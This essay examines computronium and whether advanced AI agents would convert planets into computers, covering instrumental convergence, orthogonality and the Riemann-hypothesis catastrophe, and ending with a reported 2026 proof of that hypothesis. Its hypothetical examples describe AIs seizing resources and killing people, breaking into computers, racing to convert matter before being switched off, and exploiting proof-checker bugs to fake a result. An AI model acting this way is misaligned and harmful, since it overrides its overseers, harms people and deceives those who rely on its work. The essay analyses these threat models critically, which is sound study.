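# Computronium: would advanced agents convert planets and stars into computers?

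## What is computronium, and who expects matter to be turned into it?

Computronium is matter arranged to be the best possible computer for its mass. Nobody has made any, and nobody knows quite what it would consist of. The word comes from physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were asking, around 1990, how closely a computer's design could follow the workings of the physical world. Science-fiction writers picked it up, and so did people who think about the far future of artificial intelligence. Many of them expect a superintelligence, an agent that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, to turn planets and eventually stars into computronium, more or less whatever else it wants. ("Agent" here just means something that chooses actions in pursuit of goals.)

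### Programmable matter

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of MIT published a paper on what they called programmable matter. They meant a fine grid of very simple processors, spread through space, each exchanging information only with its nearest neighbours. Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues quote the original definition in *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation*. It describes a computer architecture that copies the constraints of physical matter wherever those constraints affect how efficiently the matter can compute. Engineers now usually use the phrase for materials, or swarms of tiny robots, that change shape on command.

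A grid of this kind runs a cellular automaton, in which every cell holds a few bits and updates by the same rule, using only information from nearby cells. *Crystalline Computation*, a 1998 chapter by Margolus, gives an example on a chequerboard. A cell flips between 0 and 1 exactly when two of its four neighbours hold 0 and two hold 1, and the white and black squares take turns updating. Under this simple rule, the grid behaves in some respects like a magnet. A quantity that corresponds to energy never changes, and applying the steps in reverse order recovers every earlier state. Other cellular automata are universal, meaning they can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and space.

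The word "computronium" is slightly older than the 1991 paper. It begins the title of Ivan Amato's Science News article *Computronium* (17 February 1990). According to Wiktionary's *computronium* entry, Toffoli told Amato that he thought of a machine called CAM-8 as computronium, a flexible "element" able to mimic all other elements and particles, real or imagined. CAM-8, the first thing to be given the name, was a cellular-automaton computer that was still being designed. Toffoli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the contract to build it, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, to 1989 and the first working units to 1992.

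The finished machine was good at a narrow job. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, reported that a prototype with about as much hardware as a low-end workstation updated some 3 billion one-bit cells a second, matching the supercomputers of the day on large cellular-automaton calculations. The machine never caught on, because most researchers who might have used it already had access to conventional supercomputers with software they knew, and funding for unusual parallel machines dried up.

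### From a grid to the best possible computer

The word's meaning began to shift beyond CAM-8 almost at once. In a 1992 book chapter, which Wiktionary also excerpts, Margolus compared building ever smaller computers to refining. He said engineers were concentrating the computing power already present in the laws of physics, and that one might ask, "Can we achieve 100% pure 'Computronium'?"

No signal travels at unlimited speed, so parts of a computation that must communicate quickly have to sit close together. Margolus concluded from this that only a layout with local links, such as a grid of simple processors, can reach the greatest density of computing that physics allows. Hardware can also, in principle, run reversible rules such as the chequerboard one without friction, so a large three-dimensional block would not have the usual trouble getting rid of its heat. This made the grid a serious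 candidate for the ideal computer, and its name came to mean the ideal computer itself. By 1998 Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose machines of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. With elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers at the time combined.

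By then the word was circulating online among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to move past human limits, and its origin had become unclear. In November 1998 a correspondent asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined it, and Leitl (1998) replied by quoting Margolus. A glossary kept by Anders Sandberg nevertheless credited Leitl. Bradbury (2002), in an email discussion, thought that Robert Freitas had invented the word on 18 May 1999, and asked for any earlier uses. The 1990 article rules out the 1999 date, and Toffoli's remark is the earliest use recorded on Wiktionary.

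In arguments about advanced AI, "computronium" has roughly the meaning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave it in an emailed glossary of transhumanist terms (Yudkowsky 2001). He defined it as matter transformed from its natural state into a computer of "the maximum physically achievable efficiency", and added that what qualifies depends on how advanced a technology one assumes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in much the same way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

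Bradbury, who had worked on the idea of the Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells nested around a star, came to think that there is no single best computer, because the best hardware depends on what one wants to compute. An advanced intelligence would have to choose between using the general-purpose machinery it had and spending time to build something better suited to the problem. On his view, computronium would always be "semi-optimized special purpose hardware", and it would be constantly rebuilt. He also noted that some designs need rare elements, which an agent might use up long before it had converted the whole planet. These points don't make the idea incoherent, but they do mean that "turning the Earth into computronium" need not describe one process with one finished product.

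### How much could a kilogram compute?

A convenient starting point is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* puts reasonable estimates of its computing power between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. The estimates differ by up to a hundredfold because nobody knows how much of what neurons do should count as computing.

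Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, worked out a rod-logic nanocomputer in some engineering detail, though it has never been built. It would compute with molecular rods that slide past one another. Yudkowsky's glossary gives Drexler's estimate as 10^12 processors in a one-kilogram machine, each running a billion instructions a second. That multiplies out to 10^21 operations a second, but the total in the glossary is ten times higher. The glossary also fits the kilogram into one cubic centimetre, which would make the machine far denser than any metal. Because the retelling contains errors, 10^21 is only a rough indication of scale. The estimate also assumes that engineers could place atoms to specification. Yudkowsky considered rod logic too crude to count as computronium because each working part uses hundreds or thousands of atoms.

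Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, who works on mechanical engineering and quantum computing at MIT, calculated this limit for an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He used a theorem by Margolus and Lev Levitin, which states that a physical system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components does not raise the limit, because each one then runs proportionately slower. A kilogram of matter contains E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4258 × 10^50 operations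 a second.

That number is an upper limit. Reaching it would require using all of the kilogram's mass-energy for logic, but in a real computer nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of the particles. Real computers also use billions of electrons to register a single bit, partly for reliability. Lloyd says explicitly that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the limit, however ingenious the engineers.

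Even so, the bound is at least 34 powers of ten above the brain. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* gives the example of a machine with the mass of one brain that reaches only a billionth of the limit, yet could run about 10^25 brains in real time. The bound grows in proportion to mass, so for a computer as heavy as the Earth (6 × 10^24 kilograms) it is roughly 3 × 10^75 operations a second. Scaling up the rod-logic figure gives about 6 × 10^45. Both results come from multiplication alone and don't account for gravity, power supply, cooling, or Bradbury's point that the Earth may not contain the right elements in the right amounts.

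### Goals, means and expected utility

Whether anyone would want that much computing depends on their goals, and the literature on this question uses terms from philosophy and decision theory.

Suppose Ana wants to be at her sister's wedding for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. She also wants a train ticket and a charged phone, but only because they help her get there, so those are instrumental goals. If the wedding moved online, she would no longer want the ticket.

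Now suppose she can take the train or drive. The train has a 90% chance of getting her there on time and a 10% chance of a cancellation, in which case she misses the wedding. If she drives, she has a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving late. To choose, she needs to know how much she minds each outcome. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Let Ana's be 10 for arriving on time, 4 for arriving late and 0 for missing it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

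- Train: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Car: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so here it takes the train. If Ana minded lateness less and gave it an 8, the car would score 9.4 and she would drive. Only her utility function would have changed, since the facts about trains and traffic are the same in both cases.

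Ana's utility function gives no value to her neighbour's flower bed. If the quickest way out of the drive goes over the flowers, a maximiser with exactly this function drives over them, without any ill will. The real Ana would steer round them, because she cares about far more than one wedding. An expected-utility maximiser is an idealisation, and a superintelligence may or may not resemble one. But much of the worry about computronium is that an advanced agent would likewise destroy things its utility function leaves out, if that helped it reach its goal.

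### Those who hope for it and those who fear it

One tradition welcomes the conversion of matter into computers. LessWrong, a forum and wiki about rationality and AI, traces it to theories on which intelligence is valuable in itself. It names two people who held such a theory: Hugo de Garis, whose 2005 book *The Artilect War* is about whether humanity should build "godlike" machines, and Yudkowsky before 2001. On this view, a universe full of the best possible hardware for intelligence looks like an achievement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought of future machines as humanity's children, belongs to the same tradition, as does the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In a 2010 film, Kurzweil discussed a universe filled with computronium. He thought intelligent nanobots might bring it about from as early as the late 22nd century if they found a way around the speed of light, such as wormholes. In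 Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), a speaker wants to turn "all the available dumb matter" into computronium and think with it. Some philosophers now make a moral case for conversion based on the happy minds such hardware could run, rather than on intelligence itself.

The other tradition treats conversion as an accident. Someone gives a very capable machine a badly chosen goal that more computing would help it achieve, and the machine takes the matter it needs from wherever it can. The standard illustration is an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Such a machine need not value intelligence or hate people, who would be harmed only because they were in the way.

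Yudkowsky has been on both sides. LessWrong dates the end of his earlier view to 2001. That year, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) separated the question of creating a mind beyond the human level from the question of its benefit to the world. He listed several possibilities, including that the AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring"; "uncaring" is the relevant word for the accident story.

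The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts have different grounds. Moravec's or de Garis's future comes about if the agents in charge want intelligence to spread, which makes computing close to a final goal. In the accident story, computing is only an instrumental goal. The accident story is the more ambitious prediction because it is supposed to hold for agents with many different goals. According to LessWrong, it holds only if more computing power makes the agent better at achieving its goal, and if building the computers doesn't use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better elsewhere.

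### A weak claim and a strong one

Writers on computronium often conflate two claims that need separate support. The weak claim is that most final goals give an agent some reason to acquire more computing resources. The strong claim is that a superintelligent agent would convert planets or stars into computers.

The weak claim is only that an AI would have some reason to want a planet's worth of processors, and it might not act on that reason. Ana has some reason to keep a second car in case the first breaks down on the morning of the wedding, but she doesn't buy one because the cost is high and the gain is small. An AI might likewise leave the planet alone, perhaps because its goal is already as good as achieved, it has a better use for the matter, or it cares about whoever lives there. The strong claim requires showing that considerations like these would not stop a superintelligence. The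 main question about computronium is how far that can be shown.

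## Why would so many different goals give an agent a reason to want more computers?

The argument for the weak claim goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because almost any goal would lead it to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. A faster computer would let it look further ahead in each game, so it has a reason to get more computing power. Breaking into other people's machines might be the easiest way to get it. Nothing in the robot's utility function counts against that, just as nothing in Ana's counted against driving over the flowers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot would have a reason to rob banks, since money buys chess books and tutors.

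In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) as four basic resources. Having more of them helps with almost every goal. The 2013 version adds that most resources are in space, so even a chess robot would have a reason to explore it. The robot would also have a reason to hurry, because whoever reaches a region first can keep others from using it.

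Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers do something to counteract them. Nick Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file. Similarly, an AI could acquire processors because they help it achieve its goals, without craving them.

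Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to do so, because they are better at noticing what would help them. Three of the instrumental goals he discusses are relevant to computronium.

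One reason is cognitive enhancement, or getting better at reasoning. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. Bostrom thinks its value varies a good deal from agent to agent, but that it would be enormous for an agent that could become the first superintelligence and whose goals had no natural upper limit. A lead in reasoning might let that agent decide what happens to the Earth and the rest of the universe it could reach.

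Another widely useful goal is technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn what the agent has into what it wants. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to develop very precise manufacturing, perhaps molecule by molecule, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find.

Bostrom's passage on resource acquisition is the most important for planets and stars. He argues that even a superintelligence with nobody to impress would want more hardware than it needs to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world to live in. First, mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything the agent has a use for, including computers that let it think faster or for longer, simulated people, backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, expansion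 would take very few of the agent's own resources. It only has to build and launch one successful probe, which then copies itself, so even a small benefit could make expansion worthwhile. Impatience doesn't change this much, because an agent that cares less about distant future gains also cares less, by the same factor, about resources spent in the distant future. A probe that leaves in 100 million years can therefore still be worth launching.

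Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have a reason to gather matter from elsewhere. Such an agent would have a reason to turn everything beyond the planet into defences, and into computers that work out better ways of using the planet.

### What would the extra computing be for?

Computing can help an agent in several ways. The table shows how five of them apply to curing a disease and to making as many paperclips as possible, two goals with little in common.

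| Use of computing | Curing a disease | Making paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Better plans | Compare millions of combinations of treatments before running a trial | Compare mines, factory layouts and shipping routes before building |
| Better technology | Simulate how possible drugs bind to a protein | Design machines that get more wire from less ore and energy |
| Prediction of rivals | Work out whether a regulator or another laboratory will block the trial | Work out who will try to shut the factories, and how |
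| Checking of results | Look for relapses, and for mutations that would defeat the cure | Recount the paperclips and look for mistakes in the counting |
| Backup copies | Keep the research, and the AI itself, in a second data centre | Keep the designs, and the AI itself, on another continent or planet |

Most of these reasons appear in Omohundro's or Bostrom's work. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro connects self-preservation with using game theory to model other agents. Copies can provide insurance, and they can also advance an agent's goal directly. In *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), Omohundro points out that an AI that wants to play good chess could play more of it by copying itself, and a paperclip maker could run more factories at once.

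The five uses need very different amounts of hardware. A few backups in distant places remove most of the risk of losing everything, and they don't require a planet's worth of hardware. Planning can use far more, because there is nearly always another option to compare, though each extra comparison will tend to be worth less than the one before. Predicting rivals could turn into a race if the rivals are adding computers too. The two goals also differ in how long the agent needs the computers. Once the disease is gone and the agent has checked thoroughly, there isn't much left to compute, but a paperclip maker can always try to make another paperclip.

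According to LessWrong, a program will see more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more resources. An ordinary chess program doesn't understand this, however well it plays, but a superintelligence presumably would. *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, lists computing hardware, along with matter and energy, among the resources that agents with very different goals would probably try to control.

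The weak claim is only about most final goals because there are exceptions. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself so that the other could have everything. These cases are unusual, so the weak claim still holds.

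### Five premises of the strong claim

All of this could be true without a single planet ever becoming a computer. The strong claim needs five premises:

1. More computing still raises the agent's expected success.
2. The agent can carry out the conversion.
3. The gain exceeds the cost, including the value of other uses of the same matter.
4. Nothing in the agent's goals weighs against conversion, or at least not heavily enough to prevent it.
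5. No other agent stops the conversion or makes it too costly.

The weak claim needs only a modest form of premise 1, that in most situations some extra computing would make success at least slightly more likely. The strong claim needs premise 1 to remain true when the agent already has a huge amount of computing and is considering a planet's worth more. It also needs the other four premises to be true.

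Suppose an AI wants only to find a cure for a disease. Its utility function assigns 100 to finding one and 0 to failing, and with its present computers it has a 95% chance. Converting the Earth would raise that chance to 96%, and its expected utility from 95 to 96. If nothing else matters to this AI and nobody can stop it, it converts the Earth, because an expected-utility maximiser takes any net gain, however small. But suppose the conversion also used up materials the AI needed for its laboratories, lowering its chance by two points. Expected utility would then be 94, less than the original 95, so premise 3 would fail and the AI would leave the Earth alone. Or suppose the materials didn't matter, but the utility function subtracted 1,000 for the loss of human life on Earth. Conversion would then score 96 − 1,000 = −904, and premise 4 would fail.

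Bostrom gives exceptions to all five premises. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, which weakens premise 1. He compares such an agent to a sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents might also want to remain ignorant of certain things. Premise 2 is weaker if space travel takes a lot of resources, or if the agent can't turn raw matter into useful equipment, because expansion may then not be worth the effort.

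Bostrom also notes that acquiring knowledge takes time, storage and processing, and that developing a technology can use more resources than the technology will ever return. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is a more exact version of premise 3. An agent gets the most from its resources when a little more would do equal good in every use. If another tonne of metal would produce more paperclips as factory equipment than as processors, a paperclip maximiser should put it into the factory.

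On premise 4, Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might have a final value that rules out some technologies, or might have bound itself earlier not to develop them. Rivals are the main difficulty for premise 5. If others of similar power have already taken the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands the strategic questions facing a superintelligence that isn't sure whether it has rivals.

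His boldest conclusion is that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition. But he draws it for a superintelligence that has mature technology and no significant rivals, which comes close to assuming premises 2 and 5. Much of the support for premise 3 then comes from the claim that probes take few resources. That would make matter easy to gather, but it doesn't establish whether the agent should turn that matter into computers or into something else.

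Critics have concentrated on premise 4. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are often confused: that something would help agents reach their goals, that agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent's other goals can outweigh even a strong instrumental reason.

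Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar view of Omohundro's argument in *AI prediction case study 5*. They thought it nearly certain that an AI of an ordinary design *could* develop the drives Omohundro described, but they thought the claim that it very likely *would* needed further assumptions. One is that the AI would have the drives so strongly that it would sacrifice anything else to its goal. They found this plausible if its utility function was much simpler than human morality, but said nobody had proved it. They also compared AIs with people, many of whom turn down well-paid careers or make no effort to become more rational. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who give up money or mental sharpness for something they enjoy more are trading a means for an end, which Omohundro's argument allows.

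### Can a superintelligence want something trivial?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one and anywhere on the other. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't make premise 4 false, because a mind clever enough to take a planet apart could still have making paperclips as its final goal.

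In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them. The same plans would work for an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, so it is hard to see why wanting them would make an agent worse at planning.

The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever it takes to understand them fully. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That may be irrational, but it needn't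 make him bad at planning. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the orthogonality thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence comes with values built in. On this view, stories about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. The argument may be right about animals, but it doesn't show that a highly intelligent system with other values is impossible to build. It is stronger as an argument about which systems are likely. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't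 tell us how easy any of them would be to make.

He did think in 2012 that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build into an agent than human values. Thorstad doubts that this holds for systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence looking for a cancer cure gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Asked whether it would do this, GPT-4o refused for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that future systems won't misread their instructions so crudely. It is much weaker evidence about what they will want, since an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it.

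The strong claim depends on the orthogonality thesis, but the weak claim doesn't, because even a kind superintelligence would have uses for more computers. If great intelligence always brought enough concern for living things, premise 4 would be false of every superintelligence that had to destroy them to get its computers. But the thesis doesn't establish premise 4 on its own, because if almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, so can the goal of leaving the Earth as it is. To expect a harmful agent, one also needs a reason to think that developers will fail to give an AI harmless goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats this as a separate premise about how hard it is to be confident of an AI's goals before releasing it, and is unsure whether it will turn out to be true.

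## What is the Riemann-hypothesis catastrophe, and what changed when an AI proved the hypothesis?

The Riemann-hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about an AI given the harmless-looking goal of proving a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI realises that more computing would help, so it turns the solar system into computronium, killing everyone in the process. When people first told this story, nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI proved it using existing computers, so we can now compare part of the story with what happened.

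Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Primes get rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the conjecture by imagining that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of all the others. This model predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, the true count up to any number never differs from the prediction by much more than the square root of that number. For a million, the square root is 1,000 and the difference is only 129. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In that form, the hypothesis is that all the function's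 non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The Riemann hypothesis suits the story because it was very hard to prove, and asking for a proof seemed perfectly safe, since a proof is only a document.

### From Minsky to Bostrom

In the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. No text by Minsky containing the suggestion has turned up, so it may have been a spoken remark. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* calls Minsky only a possible source of the idea. Minsky found such scenarios hard to take seriously because he expected developers to test an AI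 thoroughly before they deployed it.

Yudkowsky had already published a larger version of the catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, in which the AI takes the whole solar system, builds computronium instead of supercomputers, and exterminates humanity. He used it to illustrate a worry that people kept raising about "Friendly" AI (AI whose goals benefit people), not to predict a likely outcome. He called the error a "subgoal stomp", in which an AI pursues an instrumental goal in a way that wrecks the final goal it was supposed to serve.

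Yudkowsky thought this could happen by mistake. If someone asks an AI that wants to help people for a proof, the proof is only an instrumental goal. Destroying the solar system to find it would defeat nearly all of the AI's goals, probably including delivering the proof to the person who asked, so the AI would do this only if it failed to look far enough ahead. As a simple safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI check how many grams of matter an action would affect before taking it, and think much longer about actions that affect a lot. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that people would object, and that a system prone to such mistakes would first make many smaller ones in the laboratory.

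The catastrophe could also come from the AI's design, if somebody made the proof its final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". A person who asks for a proof wants someone to be around to read it and wouldn't kill six billion people, roughly the world's population at the time, to get it. An AI whose only goal is the proof has neither preference. Yudkowsky added that milder forms of the same error were common among people who hoped to control AIs by giving them fixed orders.

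Minsky's faith in testing resembles Yudkowsky's point about small mistakes in the laboratory. Testing works much better for an AI that makes mistakes than for one with the wrong goal. A weak AI that wanted nothing but a proof would do mathematics on the machines its developers gave it, because it would have no way of getting others. The testers would see it working hard and learn little about what it would do if it could seize a data centre.

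Bostrom made the story famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His AI has the final goal of evaluating the hypothesis, and the matter it converts into computers includes the bodies of the people who wanted to know the answer. The story illustrates what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for a goal, at the expense of humanity's future. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, lists the Riemann case beside the AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom calls both failures malignant because they involve human extinction. Such a failure leaves no chance to try again, and it can happen only to developers who have in a way succeeded, because only an extraordinarily competent agent could fail on this scale.

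The Riemann case shows why an agent might want computronium much more clearly than the paperclip case does. Paperclips are made of metal, so a paperclip maker has a use for planets even if it never needs another computer. A proof takes up almost no room, so everything the AI takes goes into the means of getting the proof.

The case also differs from perverse instantiation, Bostrom's term for an AI meeting its goal in a way nobody intended. The guide's example is an AI that has to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. The Riemann AI could deliver exactly what its makers asked for, a correct proof with no tricks, and still kill everyone.

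The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, thinks that stories of this kind project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want to depose its masters. Bostrom could accept the first point, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. But the Riemann AI's goal is to get its proof, not to depose anyone. Pinker's objection works better against stories in which machines seek power for its own sake.

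### Finding a proof, checking it, or never finding one

People tell the story in at least three ways, and each needs a different assumption about the goal.

In the simplest version, the AI has no proof and converts matter into computers to find one. If nothing else matters to it and nobody can stop it, any net rise in its chance of success is reason enough to convert a planet, as with the AI that wanted only to cure a disease. Extra computers raise that chance only if the problem is too hard for ordinary hardware, or at least if the AI believes it might be.

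Dismantling a planet is slow, so an AI that expected to find a proof within a few months could try that first and turn to the planet only if it failed. It would need a further reason to start converting the planet immediately, such as a goal that rewards speed or a worry that people will switch it off if it waits.

This version at least has an end. Yudkowsky described "once-off" goals, which no later event can undo once the agent has met them. Having found a proof could be one such goal. He wasn't sure what an AI would do after meeting its only goal, since every action would then be worth zero to it. He thought it would most likely become inactive, pursue a leftover instrumental goal, or act at random. None of this would help people who died while the AI was searching for the proof.

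In another version, the AI already has a proof and converts matter into computers to become surer that the proof is right. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure and more checking would raise that to 99.99999%. If a correct proof is worth 100 to it and a wrong one 0, its expected utility rises by 0.00009. Bostrom's argument about ten paperclips works in the same way. An agent that wants only to have made ten paperclips can always count them again, and it prefers a slightly higher chance that there are ten to doing nothing. Yudkowsky had noted in 2001 that even an extremely small gain might be enough for an AI to convert the solar system if its goals took no account of what was already there.

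The scenario requires the AI to have the goal that the proof actually be correct. If its goal were only to run a particular check and get the answer "valid", it would be finished once it had done so. The AI must also never treat any level of confidence as good enough, and it is disputed whether a real agent would keep checking forever for that reason.

The AI in the story could also search forever, if no proof exists. Before November 2026 nobody could rule this out. The hypothesis might have been false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms that mathematicians normally use. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms.

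Bostrom's choice of the word "evaluate" matters. If the hypothesis had been false, a finite calculation would have revealed a zero off the critical line, and an AI with the goal of evaluating the hypothesis could have reported this and stopped, while an AI with the goal of *proving* it would have had an impossible job. If the hypothesis had been true but unprovable, both AIs could have gone on forever. An AI can check all possible proofs in order of length, but the failure of every proof so far never shows that the next one will fail. The AI could never finish this search, however much matter it used. More matter would only let it check slightly longer proofs, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length.

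### The proof of November 2026

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee gave an AI roughly the task in the story. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the employee told an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying, it improved a long-standing result on the minimum fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

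On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. By then, Aaronson notes, AI had also shown that the non-trivial zeros can't be more than 3/8 away from the line, which already has many of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was working on the problem with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline, taken from Alpöge's announcement, that starts with one of OpenAI's arguments on 6 October and ends with a proof on 16 November.

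Alpöge had found two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument derives from a method that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. His method uses the fact that a function can have the same zero several times over, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested how long a chain of constructions would be needed to imitate a repeated zero. This history suggests that the two of them reached the proof by finding the right ideas rather than by searching through an enormous list of possibilities.

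Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, for the newsletter Understanding AI, that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had found every step valid. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions.

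Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his team at the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker then went through the 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the results depend and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

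Anthropic has published no figure for the computing that went into finding the proof, but even a generous guess is far below what a planet-sized computer could do. If Claude had run a million chips at full speed for the whole six weeks, each doing 10^16 operations a second, it would have performed about 3.5 × 10^28 operations. The Earth-mass computer made of Drexler's molecular rods, at 6 × 10^45 operations a second, would do that many in less than 10^−17 seconds. The two kinds of operation aren't strictly equivalent, and the estimate leaves out the computing Anthropic used to train Claude, but neither correction could close the gap.

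One human brain, without a data centre, may be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working without AI on a different proof, in a manuscript that Mowshowitz puts at 940 pages. Masullo says it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

### When is the goal achieved?

The real proof also shows that the outcome of the story depends heavily on what the AI counts as success. An AI that wanted a proof that Lean would accept could have stopped by 21 November. It might also have found a much easier way. Aaronson points out that faults in Lean's core have let people prove that 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such faults to "prove" something false. He saw no sign that this had happened with Alpöge's proof, and later checks have found none. But an AI with this goal and no scruples would do better to look for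 a bug than to take Jupiter apart, even though the resulting proof would be worthless to its makers.

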